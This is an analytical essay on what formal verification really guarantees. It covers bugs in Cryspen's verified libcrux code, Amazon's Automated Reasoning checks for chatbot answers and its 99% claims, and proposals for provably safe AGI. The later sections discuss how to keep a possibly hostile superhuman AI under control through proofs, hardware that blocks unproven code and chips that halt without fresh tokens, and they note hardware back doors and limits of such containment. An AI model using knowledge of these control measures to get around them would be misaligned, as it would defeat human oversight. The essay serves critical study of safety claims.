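Bhargavan wrote on 12 February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he would be very interested in one that verification should have caught. Kobeissi's firm responded the same day with three examples in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

The first is a rounding mistake that had been in the specification since August 2024. ML-KEM compresses numbers before sending them and expands them afterwards, and each step divides and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing. Compression divides by 3329, so the specification correctly adds 1664. Expansion divides by a power of two, such as 16, and should add 8, but the specification adds 1664 there too, so expanding 0 gives 104 instead of 0. The Rust program adds the right number and returns 0.

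The second error is also in the specification, which adds two polynomials written in different mathematical forms without first converting one to match the other. The Rust program does the conversion, as the standard requires.

The third is a false statement in a proof about code that reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095. According to the statement, every one of these numbers fits into a single bit. Somebody apparently copied it from the code for one-bit numbers and forgot to change the limit.

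A proof checker should reject such a statement, but it had not been set to check this one. Cryspen's build settings put modules with slow proofs on a list that F* accepts without proof, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed this setting. Cryspen's status file nevertheless marked the module "yes" for correctness, while a comment at the top of the code labeled it "Lax", the term for a superficial check. Bhargavan wrote that any change to the code "must reverify all the code" before Cryspen accepts it. The two accounts conflict, and Symbolic Software's is easier to test because it identifies the setting.

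The fourth error, which concerns ML-DSA, is a wrong specification of multiplication. It undermines proofs for AVX2, a set of instructions on Intel processors, because those proofs rely on the specification as an axiom.

None of the first three examples shows libcrux computing a wrong result, so they don't refute Bhargavan's claim if "verified code" means the program that people run. The claim is much harder to defend if the phrase also includes the specification and the proofs. Either way, "verified" is a strange word for a module whose proofs nobody ran.

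Symbolic Software overstates its case when it argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the program matches a wrong specification. The program is right, so an attempt to prove that it matches a wrong specification should fail, and the engineers would then look for the reason. The unfinished SHA-3 proof exposed a wrong program in this way. A specification error is more dangerous when the program contains the same mistake, because then the proof succeeds.

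### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan's article, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, gives a much better account of libcrux than the product page did. He writes that Cryspen has not yet verified the whole library and that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. He also warns that compilers can turn carefully written code into code whose running time leaks secrets, and that Cryspen has no proof that rules this out. Anyone for whom protection against such timing attacks is crucial should talk to the company first.

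As evidence for the method, he cites HACL*, an older verified library that he also worked on and that supplies part of libcrux. HACL* has 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, including in how it handled byte order, so most of the errors came from a little over 1% of the code. This record is a good argument for verification, but it also means that Cryspen knew from experience where to expect bugs when it advertised libcrux as free of them.

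Bhargavan maintains that in talks, and to customers, Cryspen always explained what it had verified and what it had assumed. He also said that the company had begun rewriting its documentation that week. On its later page, *libcrux*, Cryspen uses a sales pitch hardly longer than the old one. It claims only that verification eliminates two kinds of bug "from large sections of its codebase", and it states that the library is still a pre-release version. The current introduction to the code warns that the Rust functions that programmers use to call the HACL* code may be unverified.

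The two sides also disagree about how Kobeissi reported the bugs. He sent four corrections through Cryspen's public code repository. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), Cryspen closed all four, blocked Symbolic Software's account, called the firm's disclosures "irresponsible" and then used the fixes without credit.

Cryspen's *Security Policy* asks people to report vulnerabilities privately and says the company will close reports that don't comply. This is sensible because a public correction also alerts attackers to a flaw before users have installed the update. The complaint about credit is at least partly wrong. The hpke-rs advisory, which Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* reproduces, names Kobeissi as the first to report both the counter bug and a missing security check.

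Cryspen also published an advisory for libcrux itself, recorded in GCVE's *GHSA-435G-FCV3-8J26* (2026), and promised to issue one for every later release that fixes bugs. Before that, an outside developer had filed the only advisory about the bug Valsorda found. Another entry for the libcrux bugs, DevGuard's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026), appeared in August 2026 and lists their severity as 8.7 out of 10. In one of these bugs, Cryspen's code performed a step in key generation twice, which removed 5 of 256 bits of randomness. Kobeissi accepts that the remaining 251 bits are enough to prevent anyone from guessing a key.

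The same article on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, also reported five bugs in three other Cryspen projects. The most telling one is in Bertie, a TLS program that researchers had used for formal verification. According to Symbolic Software, the researchers had concentrated on the cryptographic properties of the opening exchange between two computers. But Bertie never checked whether a website's certificate came from a trusted authority or named the right website, so a user could have had an encrypted connection to an impostor.

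### How Amazon describes its proofs

Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure there. He sorts the failures into five types and proposes a simple way to audit for them. In his view, the two projects differ in how they manage these failures, which he judges by whether they document them systematically, run the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and tell users clearly what the proofs cover.

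AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes its repository as a collection of material for verifying "portions of AWS libcrypto". Readers who see the word "portions" won't assume that the proofs cover everything, but a programmer still needs the detailed documentation to find out which portions they cover.

Kobeissi had suggested similar wording for libcrux in February. He wrote that an honest description would say that the company had verified portions of its Rust code against certain properties, and that security also depends on the compiler, the processor, the operating system and other components. He doubted that such a description would sell. Cryspen's revised page comes close to the first half of that description.

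Developers can label a library cautiously and still overstate what they proved. Verified Garbage (2026) is an encryption library written entirely by AI models, with proofs in Lean. Its name is modest, and its developers call it "experimental" in the title of their announcement. They prove properties of the processor instructions, including that the running time reveals no secrets, so they don't have to trust a compiler. But they also write that formal verification "ensures that it's safe", which substitutes safety for the specific properties they proved, as Cryspen did.

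### Gaps in the translation from Rust to F*

Even when someone runs all the proofs, they apply to the F* translation and not to the Rust program that people run. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines whether hax preserves a program's meaning when translating it. It presents five short programs, each with a security gap that the proofs miss. All five pass ordinary tests, and hax translates them without a warning. The programs are demonstrations, so they don't show that libcrux contains the same gaps.

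In one of them, the code sets a bit of a secret key that it should clear. The next line tells F* to assume that the bit is clear. This assumption contradicts the code, so F* accepts every later claim about the function. A reviewer could find the false assumption by searching the code for "assume", but someone who sees only that the proof succeeded would have no reason to look.

Another program uses ChaCha20, a cipher that rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library includes rotation as an assumption, without defining what it does. A version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would therefore pass the same proof, although it would be a weaker cipher. Ordinary testing would help here, because the wrong version would not reproduce the published examples of correct output.

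A third program exploits a difference that Bhargavan and colleagues had already mentioned in 2024. In the F* version, a program halts when a number becomes too large, while a Rust program built for release usually continues with a wrong number. This matters when unverified code calls a verified function with an input outside the permitted range. If all the code is verified, the difference has no effect because the proofs rule out numbers that are too large.

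F* accepts these three programs in full. The other two fail the full check for a technical reason unrelated to their gaps, but according to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, projects skip the check for such modules in practice. One of the two imitates how ML-DSA creates signatures, drawing candidates until it finds one that does not leak the secret key. Because of a fault in hax, nobody can prove anything about what this loop does, so F* would not detect the error if the programmer reversed the test and released the leaky candidates. Kobeissi reported the fault to hax's developers before publishing and says they can fix it by changing one line.

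He uses "theatre" for verification that a company claims but does not perform, and "facade" for verification that covers less than it seems to. He also credits hax, which produced genuine proofs and rejected programs that broke their specification when he tested it on simple arithmetic and on loops with a fixed number of iterations.

### A machine-checked proof that allowed attacks

All of this evidence comes from one critic with a commercial interest. Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, studied a different system and found worse problems. They examined a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true, such as that they know a password, without revealing the secret behind it. A team that included Pereira had written a version of the protocol with machine-checked proofs and presented it as high-assurance software.

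The proofs were supposed to establish that nobody can convince an honest checker of a false statement, and that the checker learns nothing about the secret. Oechsner and colleagues showed that both guarantees fail. The first proof contained a mistake that let a cheater pass off false statements as true. The second relied on a faulty definition of "learns nothing" that the team had taken from earlier work, and a checker could recover the secret even though the software met that definition. Unlike the specification errors in libcrux, these mistakes left the software open to attack.

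### What better disclosure would have revealed

The table sorts these failures by whether an accurate account of what had been proved would have warned users.

| Failure | Would users have been warned? | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-order and counter bugs | Yes, that no proof covered this code | Testing and review |
| False statement about 12-bit numbers | Yes, that nobody had checked the proof | Running the proof |
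| Wrong rounding and missing conversion in the ML-KEM specification | Only that nobody had checked the proofs | Running the proofs or comparing the specification with the standard |
| False assumption in the hax demonstration | Only if the account listed every assumption | Reviewing the assumptions |
| Flawed zero-knowledge proofs | No | Expert review of the definitions and proofs |

The nine bugs in unverified code are ordinary programming mistakes, and a better product page would not have prevented them. But the missing disclosure harmed customers by giving them a reason to trust that code more than other code. If Cryspen had told them which parts were unverified, they could have tested those parts more thoroughly or waited for a later version.

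Cryspen published a status file that covered the skipped proofs, but it was wrong because somebody wrote "yes" in it without a link to the actual check. A longer file would have had the same problem. If the build system had generated the file from the proofs it ran, the entry for the 12-bit code would have been "no". That would have warned users and might have prompted an engineer to run the proof and discover the mistake.

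No label could have revealed the faulty definition in the zero-knowledge protocol, because the people who wrote the definition believed it was right. Publishing it still helped, because Oechsner and colleagues could then examine it. But a customer would have needed their expertise to see the problem, and even Pereira, who helped write the original software, missed it the first time.

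## Amazon's automated reasoning checks for chatbot answers

The libcrux specifications contained mistakes even though experts had written them. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, in which language models write the rules that a proof relies on. It compares a chatbot's answers with a company's own policies, such as an airline's refund policy. AWS previewed the service in December 2024 and released it in August 2025 as part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for businesses that run chatbots on Amazon's cloud.

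The service is meant to catch hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot makes as fluently as true ones. If an airline's chatbot wrongly promises someone a refund, the airline may face a legal claim. Many other safeguards use a second language model to evaluate the first one's answer, while AWS advertises its checks as mathematical.

### From a handbook to a verdict

A company first uploads a document, for instance its staff handbook. A language model splits the text into passages and turns them into variables and if-then rules in formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, gives this rule about parental leave as an example:

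`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

In words, anyone who works full-time and has been there for more than 12 months is eligible. People at the company can read the rules in this notation or in English and correct them.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables. Suppose an employee writes that he works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells him he can take parental leave. The question is translated into two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the answer into the claim `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. Several models translate independently, and if too few of them agree, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.

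In the last step, a solver (a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true) looks for a case in which the rules and the premises hold but the claim is false. If no such case exists, the claim follows from the rules and the verdict is "valid". A claim that contradicts the rules is "invalid". If the claim could be true or false depending on facts that nobody mentioned, the verdict is "satisfiable". The service returns the verdict but does not block the answer. The company's software then has to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

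### A correct proof of a wrong answer

Only the solver's step is mathematical. AWS explains this clearly in the documentation: the translation "may contain errors" because language models do it, while the solver's result is right if the translation is. The service therefore offers a conditional guarantee:

> If the rules match the document, and the formulas match the question and the answer, then an answer marked "valid" follows from the document and the stated facts.

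An invented case shows what happens when the first condition fails. A handbook says that full-time employees may take parental leave after 12 months of service. Several pages later, it says that the three-month probation period does not count as service. A full-time employee therefore needs 15 months in the job. The language model overlooks the second sentence and writes:

$$\text{full-time} \;\land\; \text{months} \ge 12 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{eligible}$$

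Maria has worked there full-time for 13 months. She asks whether she can take leave, and the chatbot says yes. Every model translates the conversation correctly. The solver finds that 13 is at least 12 and returns "valid" with the rule that justifies it. The proof is correct, but Maria has to wait another two months.

The models translate her conversation independently, but they all use the same faulty rule, so their agreement gives the wrong verdict a confidence score of 1.0.

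The company could have tested the rule on made-up questions, as AWS recommends, but only a question about somebody with between 12 and 15 months of service would have exposed the error. For somebody with six months or two years, the right rule and the wrong one give the same verdict. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a model to spot wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Such a model could catch the error in Maria's rule, but because it is statistical, it could also miss it.

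Amazon's researchers met a similar problem in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel although their flight operated, and further down lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The language model translated both passages without connecting them, so the two rules contradicted each other for a passenger denied boarding. The solver returned "impossible," and the researchers could repair the rules. In Maria's case the exception is missing altogether, so there is no contradiction for the solver to detect.

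The service's verdict can also be wrong when all the rules are correct. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for fake notes, the service may mark this as valid.

The solver also doesn't check whether the premises are true. YOU (2025), an infrastructure architect at KINTO Technologies, tried the service on a sample medical document from AWS and described the result in *The Secret to Achieving 99% Accuracy in Generative AI*. The software had turned an example patient in the document into a rule that any patient matching the example is high-risk. The service then validated an answer that called a Mr. Foo high-risk "since this is a patient with specific characteristics from guidance". The only information about him in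 the question was that he needed caution with medication. The solver apparently accepted a premise that came from the answer itself.

### What the 99% measures

AWS's release announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), promised "up to 99% verification accuracy, providing provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". A shorter AWS notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Neither names a test or describes any data.

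The longer claim combines "provable" with a 99% figure, but the two describe different things. "Provable" fairly describes the solver. Since a proof can't be 99% right, the percentage can only describe the whole service, including translation, and such a figure comes from testing.

The likeliest source appeared three months later, when Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported "soundness" above 99%. All but one of them work for AWS. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

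$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers marked valid}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

An, Bayless and colleagues give updated results in a later version of the paper. The service checked 563 pairs of questions and answers three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. It approved correct answers 169 times and wrong ones 10 times. It withheld approval from wrong answers 548 times and from correct ones 962 times.

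| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Decisions that were not wrong approvals | 99.4% |
| Precision | Approved answers that were correct | 94.4% |
| Accuracy | Decisions that were right | 42.4% |
| Recall | Correct answers that the service approved | 14.9% |

If the 99% comes from this test, "accuracy" is the wrong word for it, because the accuracy was 42%. The shorter notice is further off, because the service detected only about one in seven correct responses. This is a numerical example of a swapped property.

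A high soundness score is easy to achieve. A guardrail scores 100% if it rejects every answer, and 99% if it approves every answer from a chatbot that is right 99% of the time. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards withholding approval, and they report recall alongside it. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a wrong answer will get through.

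An employee like Maria instead wants to know whether she can rely on the one approved answer she has seen, which is what precision measures. In the test, about one approval in 18 was wrong. That rate depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong, and a third of the test answers were wrong on purpose. If a chatbot gave 95% correct answers and the service's error rates stayed the same, it would approve about 1,430 answers out of 10,000, and only about 9 of those would be wrong.

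It is uncertain whether the error rates would be the same for real chatbots' answers. The researchers started from ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents, and made the wrong answers mechanically by removing a condition from a correct answer, negating its claim or merging contradictory conditions. They concede that real chatbots may make different mistakes. They published the method and the results but not the extended data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. Nobody independent of Amazon appears to have measured the service's error rates. YOU's trial was a walkthrough with a handful of examples.

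In the first version, Bayless and colleagues called 99% soundness "unattainable by existing" approaches. The later version includes LINC, an older system that also combines a language model with logic, which scored 99.9% on soundness. LINC is hardly a practical rival, because it approved less than 7% of the correct answers and failed to process 696 of the 1,689 cases. But its score contradicts the original claim, which the later version omits.

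### The announcements beside the documentation

AWS made its strongest claims in its preview notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024). AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate and said that automated reasoning tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". That is true of the solver, but the confidence score is a prediction about whether the translation is accurate, and the verdict depends on it.

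In its documentation, AWS tells customers that "valid" covers only the parts of an answer that the software managed to translate. It also warns that the checks do not detect off-topic answers or protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the chatbot in a text. The checks work only in English. In the release announcement, AWS said they could process up to 122,880 tokens (word fragments) at once, or about 100 pages, but the documentation sets a much lower limit of 50,000 characters per document. Customers can split a longer document and merge the parts.

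The longer announcements give a fuller account than their headlines. The 2025 one explains how to review the rules and test them. The 2024 one, AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, describes high accuracy as the result of "an iterative process". It also gives an example of a translation failure, in which the software might not recognise the phrase "full-time" if the variable for full-time work is described only as "works more than 20 hours per week". A customer who read that far would understand that somebody has to check the rules, but neither announcement states plainly that the proof gives no assurance if the rules are wrong.

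### What the news reports kept

VentureBeat's *AWS Bedrock upgrades to add model teaching, hallucination detector* reported in 2024 that the service uses mathematics "to prove that a response is correct". This wording omits the assumption about translation and replaces "follows from the company's rules" with "correct". Amazon's preview notice had already made both changes, so the reporter accurately repeated Amazon's claim.

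VentureBeat's article on the 2025 release, *For regulated industries, AWS's neurosymbolic AI promises safe, explainable agent automation*, drops more of the conditions. It attributes to Byron Cook, an AWS vice president, the claim that the checks validate "truth or correctness" by proving that a model did not hallucinate. This claim also presents a 99% figure as a certainty. Cook co-wrote the paper that reports the 10 wrong approvals.

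*AWS adds automated reasoning guardrails to verify AI model output* covers the same release and keeps an important condition, that the service checks output "against a specific set of verified domain knowledge". "Verified" is too generous, since the company may have reviewed the rules carefully or not at all.

Of these reports, ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* gives the clearest warning. Its subheading limits the tool to "specific use cases", and its first paragraph cites experts who told the magazine that the tool would not prevent every hallucination. Yet the article later says the checks "ensure" that output aligns with known facts, whereas AWS had written that they "help prevent" errors.

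Some coverage presented the chatbot checks alongside Amazon's older proofs. In AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), an AWS employee explains that customers who turn on a certain setting have an assurance that their stored files will never be public, and the article then turns to the chatbot checks. AWS's preview announcement makes the same connection by mentioning its verified cryptography. But storage permissions and encryption code are already in a formal language, while chatbot answers must first be translated from English. A reader could easily trust the chatbot checks as much as the older proofs, even though this translation step is much less reliable.

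Sceptics of a claim can also drop its conditions. Data Phoenix's *Automated Reasoning checks are the new Amazon Bedrock guardrail against hallucinations* disputes Amazon's claim to have the "first and only" solution of its kind and points to a similar Microsoft feature. The newsletter leaves out that AWS had made a narrower claim, only to have the first safeguard that uses "logically accurate and verifiable reasoning".

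Researchers did not report the later figure much more carefully. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) says that the system "exceeds 99% soundness" and has a near-zero false positive rate, but leaves out the recall. The paper's abstract omits the recall too. The title of YOU's article overstates the result most, since it applies the 99% to generative AI itself. The article itself is more measured, saying that YOU had expected an automatic service but found it "quite far from being easily accessible automation".

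AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" seven months after the paper appeared, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026).

### Why a checkable set of rules is worth having

The best argument for the product is an example about an amusement park. Admission costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the total. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents and are worth a dollar each, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

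Two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot. They calculated a price of $35.75 with the full discount and assumed that credits would only make the visit more expensive. The solver found a way for the visitor to afford the visit. With the smaller discount, the fee is $38.13, and she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost her $9. She spends $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after tax, which leaves her six cents.

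A solver checks every combination that the rules allow, but its result still depends on how somebody reads the policy. If "final expense" meant the full fee of $38.13 and not the money the visitor spends, the tax would be higher, she would need $35.94, and the chatbot would be right. The chosen reading is written down in a rule, so the park's manager can inspect and change it. A language model that judges the answer directly may apply one reading without anyone noticing that another was possible.

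*Position* (2026) argues more generally that a system should end in a sound symbolic checker, because a learned judge will sometimes accept wrong answers. Amazon's numbers support this only weakly. In the same test, a panel of three language models approved 30 wrong answers, three times as many as the service, but also more than twice as many correct ones. When the service used a single translation instead of comparing three, it approved 27 wrong answers and 317 correct ones, almost the same as the panel. Much of the service's advantage therefore seems to come from withholding approval whenever the translations differ.

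The rules work better after people correct them. In the Ryanair study, the researchers spent several hours revising the rules and then ran 62 test questions. Before the revision, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. The lack of wrong approvals is weak evidence, because the test included few wrong answers and the researchers had already used some of the questions while revising. Still, a company has to correct the rules only once for each version of a policy, and every later answer benefits.

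AWS's documentation now describes a tool that would help with this, which the release announcement did not mention. A "fidelity report" scores how well the rules cover and match the document, and shows which statements each rule is based on. The scores are not proofs, but a personnel manager who looked through the report for Maria's company might notice that no rule is based on the sentence about probation.

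That kind of review gets harder as documents grow. When Amazon's researchers ran the software on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules.

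## The argument for provably safe AI and its critics

Amazon's checks deal with refunds and parental leave, and someone can usually correct a mistake. Some researchers want proofs for a much harder case, AI systems that are more capable than any human and may be hostile. *Provably safe systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes how this might work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research.

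### An opponent that cannot fake a proof

In 2023, language models could already write code, plan attacks and deceive people. Tegmark and Omohundro treat those abilities as a minimum for later systems, and they expect every AGI to hack computers as well as the best human hackers. Engineers usually make a system safe by testing it or training it to behave, then fixing the faults they find, but a clever enough adversary will look for the faults they missed.

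Mathematical proof is different, they argue, because no amount of intelligence lets anyone prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People also don't have to be as clever as the AI to benefit. Finding a proof is hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes time roughly proportional to its length. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is only about 300 lines of code. Someone who distrusts an AI can therefore ask it for a program and a proof, then run the checker.

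Computer scientists call such a program proof-carrying code. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, humans write the specification with AI help. An AI writes the program and the proof, but no AI may write the checker. Special hardware blocks any program whose proof fails. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, would run only code that provably obeys the chip's rules. Governments would require this of all providers of powerful hardware.

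They don't expect the final programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A neural network would learn a skill, and then that AI or another one would rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code. They concede that an AI may have to be an AGI already to explain its own skills this way, in which case the method could come too late.

### The step to "the only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro base the claim in their subtitle on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, anything that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can in principle be proved from them. A computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may well find it.

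Some claims about software can be proved by checking every possible input. Suppose an electronic lock has a four-digit code, and the claim is that only the right code opens it. An engineer can run the lock's program on all 10,000 codes. If no wrong code opens the lock, the test amounts to a proof; otherwise, the engineer has found the flaw.

But a burglar may bring a crowbar. To account for this, the engineers need axioms about the bolt, the door and how hard a burglar can pull. If they leave out the limit on the burglar's strength, they can't prove that the door holds, even if no real burglar is strong enough to break it. A missing proof may therefore mean only that the description is incomplete. If they set the limit too low, they can prove that the door holds when it doesn't. The theorem guarantees a proof or a counterexample relative to the axioms, but someone has to examine the door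 to tell whether the axioms fit it.

Tegmark and Omohundro vary the strength of their claim within the paper. In the subtitle, they call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. In the abstract, they call it the only path that "guarantees" safe, controlled AGI. Later they call it "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk, and in the summary they write that it "may be" the only guaranteed solution. The abstract's version is hard to dispute if only a proof counts as a guarantee. The subtitle implies that no other method could keep an AGI under control, which their argument doesn't establish.

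### What they want to prove

In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Requiring proofs of safety would stop them at every stage. The design software would not release a design unless it was provably safe for humans, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not work without proofs of safety.

Some of these proofs would be much harder than others. The table lists some of the paper's proposals, beginning with the easiest to specify. The last column gives examples of what each proof would have to assume.

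| Proposal | What a program could check | What it would take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials | That the login code accepts only valid credentials | Nobody has stolen a password or tampered with the chip |
| An AI chip stops unless it keeps receiving fresh digital tokens | Each token's signature and expiry date | The clock is right, and the people who issue tokens refuse the wrong customers |
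| An AI chip works only in permitted places | That the reported location is inside the permitted area | The location signal is genuine |
| Design software releases only molecules that are safe for humans | That a molecule is harmless in a model of the human body | The model of the human body is right |

Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with cybersecurity, where specifications are comparatively easy to write, before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". They also list unsolved hardware problems. For example, an attacker might alter a camera's video stream. In one known attack, a tiny component hidden in a chip opens a back door after a rare instruction has run often enough.

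### "Impossible according to the laws of physics"

Tegmark gave a much shorter version in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He said that by "provable" he meant "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", not persuading a judge. His examples of harm were somebody hacking the nuclear codes and starting a war, or designing a pandemic.

The laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine however someone arranges its parts, but they allow a chip that runs unproved code, which an attacker can make by bypassing the right circuit. The harm is impossible only if the chip is built in a certain way and the attacker can't change it. In the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro compare their hardware to the laws of physics only "as far as software is concerned", a limit Tegmark left out of the talk. The limit makes the comparison much fairer, since a program normally can't rewire the chip it runs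 on.

A fuller version of his sentence would read something like this:

> No program on this device can cause the harm described in the specification if the model's physics is correct, the factory built the device as described, nobody has altered it, its sensor readings are accurate, the attacker has no abilities missing from the model, and the proof checker works.

Even this covers only one device. A designed pandemic would be impossible only if every laboratory that could produce the virus had such protection, as well as anything an attacker could use to build a new laboratory, which no theorem about a chip can establish.

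Tegmark's demonstration in the talk was more modest. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automatic method extracted a Python program from the network, and they used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly, which no test could show. But the proof involves no physics, and it covers the extracted program, not the network.

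He ended by proposing that the law ban AGI that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as it bans drugs whose makers have no figures for side effects. Drug companies get those figures from trials on patients, without proving that side effects are physically impossible. His legal proposal therefore sets a far lower standard than his definition of "provable".

### A guarantee relative to a world model

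Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, take up the idea of quantitative bounds in their framework for "guaranteed safe" AI. Dalrymple works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds such research. In the framework, an AI may propose any action, but the action takes effect only if the verifier finds that it meets the specification in the world model, so nobody needs to understand how the AI came up with it.

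They grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows part of each scale.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so the training data contain hidden assumptions | 3: experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects | The specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary |
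| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: people write down a few limited safety properties | It covers everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool varies the inputs to provoke failures | A reliable limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 9 includes proofs that the chance of failure is zero "relative to the world model". The paper rates world models on a separate scale, so a flawless level 9 proof could rest on a level 2 world model, which is machine-learned and tested only by checking that it gives enough weight to known scientific models. If that model is wrong about the world, the real chance of failure may not be zero.

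The title *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* leaves out the conditions on the guarantee, although "towards" at least indicates that the work is unfinished. The abstract is much better because it includes the most important condition, that the verifier certifies the AI "relative to the world model". But it mentions only proof certificates, while the definition in the body also accepts bounds on a probability, and even estimates that would become reliable only with unlimited computing time. The specification is supposed to reflect how much risk society accepts, so a "guaranteed safe" system may carry a known risk of harm, which few people would guess from the name.

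The abstract also argues for the "necessity" of the approach, but the conclusion says only that it "may be necessary". The body of the paper mentions another possible route to the same guarantees, which is to make an AI's own decision rules understandable and prove things about them. The 2024 paper recommends a portfolio of methods that includes ordinary testing, although two of its authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had written in 2023 of "the only path".

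### Can anybody prove things about the physical world?

Critics of these proposals have asked whether anybody can produce such proofs, whether the proofs would be worth the effort, and whether words like "provable" mislead people. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is mostly about the first question. Omohundro replied to him in an online discussion, and Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

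Dickson argues that a proof can only be about a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. For the Mars lander Perseverance, he notes, engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. He also points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules.

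Omohundro disagreed with the last point. He wrote that the known laws of particle physics and gravity describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have formal models for their own fields. Another participant answered that in practice nobody derives those models from the basic laws, and that someone who knew only quantum theory and had never seen an experiment could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead take measurements and build in large margins for what they can't model. A third participant agreed with Omohundro about the physics but shared the doubts about verification.

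An older objection is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant if physicists revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raising it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate enough in everyday conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is probably the least serious of the difficulties, because engineers are much more likely to be wrong about a particular chip than about quantum theory.

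Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is true. If a machine's safety limit is 60 degrees, the model doesn't have to predict that the machine will reach 43. It only has to put a correct upper limit on the temperature, such as 50. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps more.

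This is a good reply to the claim that only a perfect model would do, but a cautious model can be impractical. Mobileye's formula, for example, requires very long gaps between cars once it allows for ice. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but Ammann herself says that nobody has certified how far the springs differ from real rubber. Without that certification, the engineers could not base a guarantee on the springs.

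### Data about the starting point

Dickson also argues that a guarantee about the world needs detailed and complete data about its initial state. Ammann replies that a model needs complete data only if it makes exact predictions, and that one that predicts ranges can work with less.

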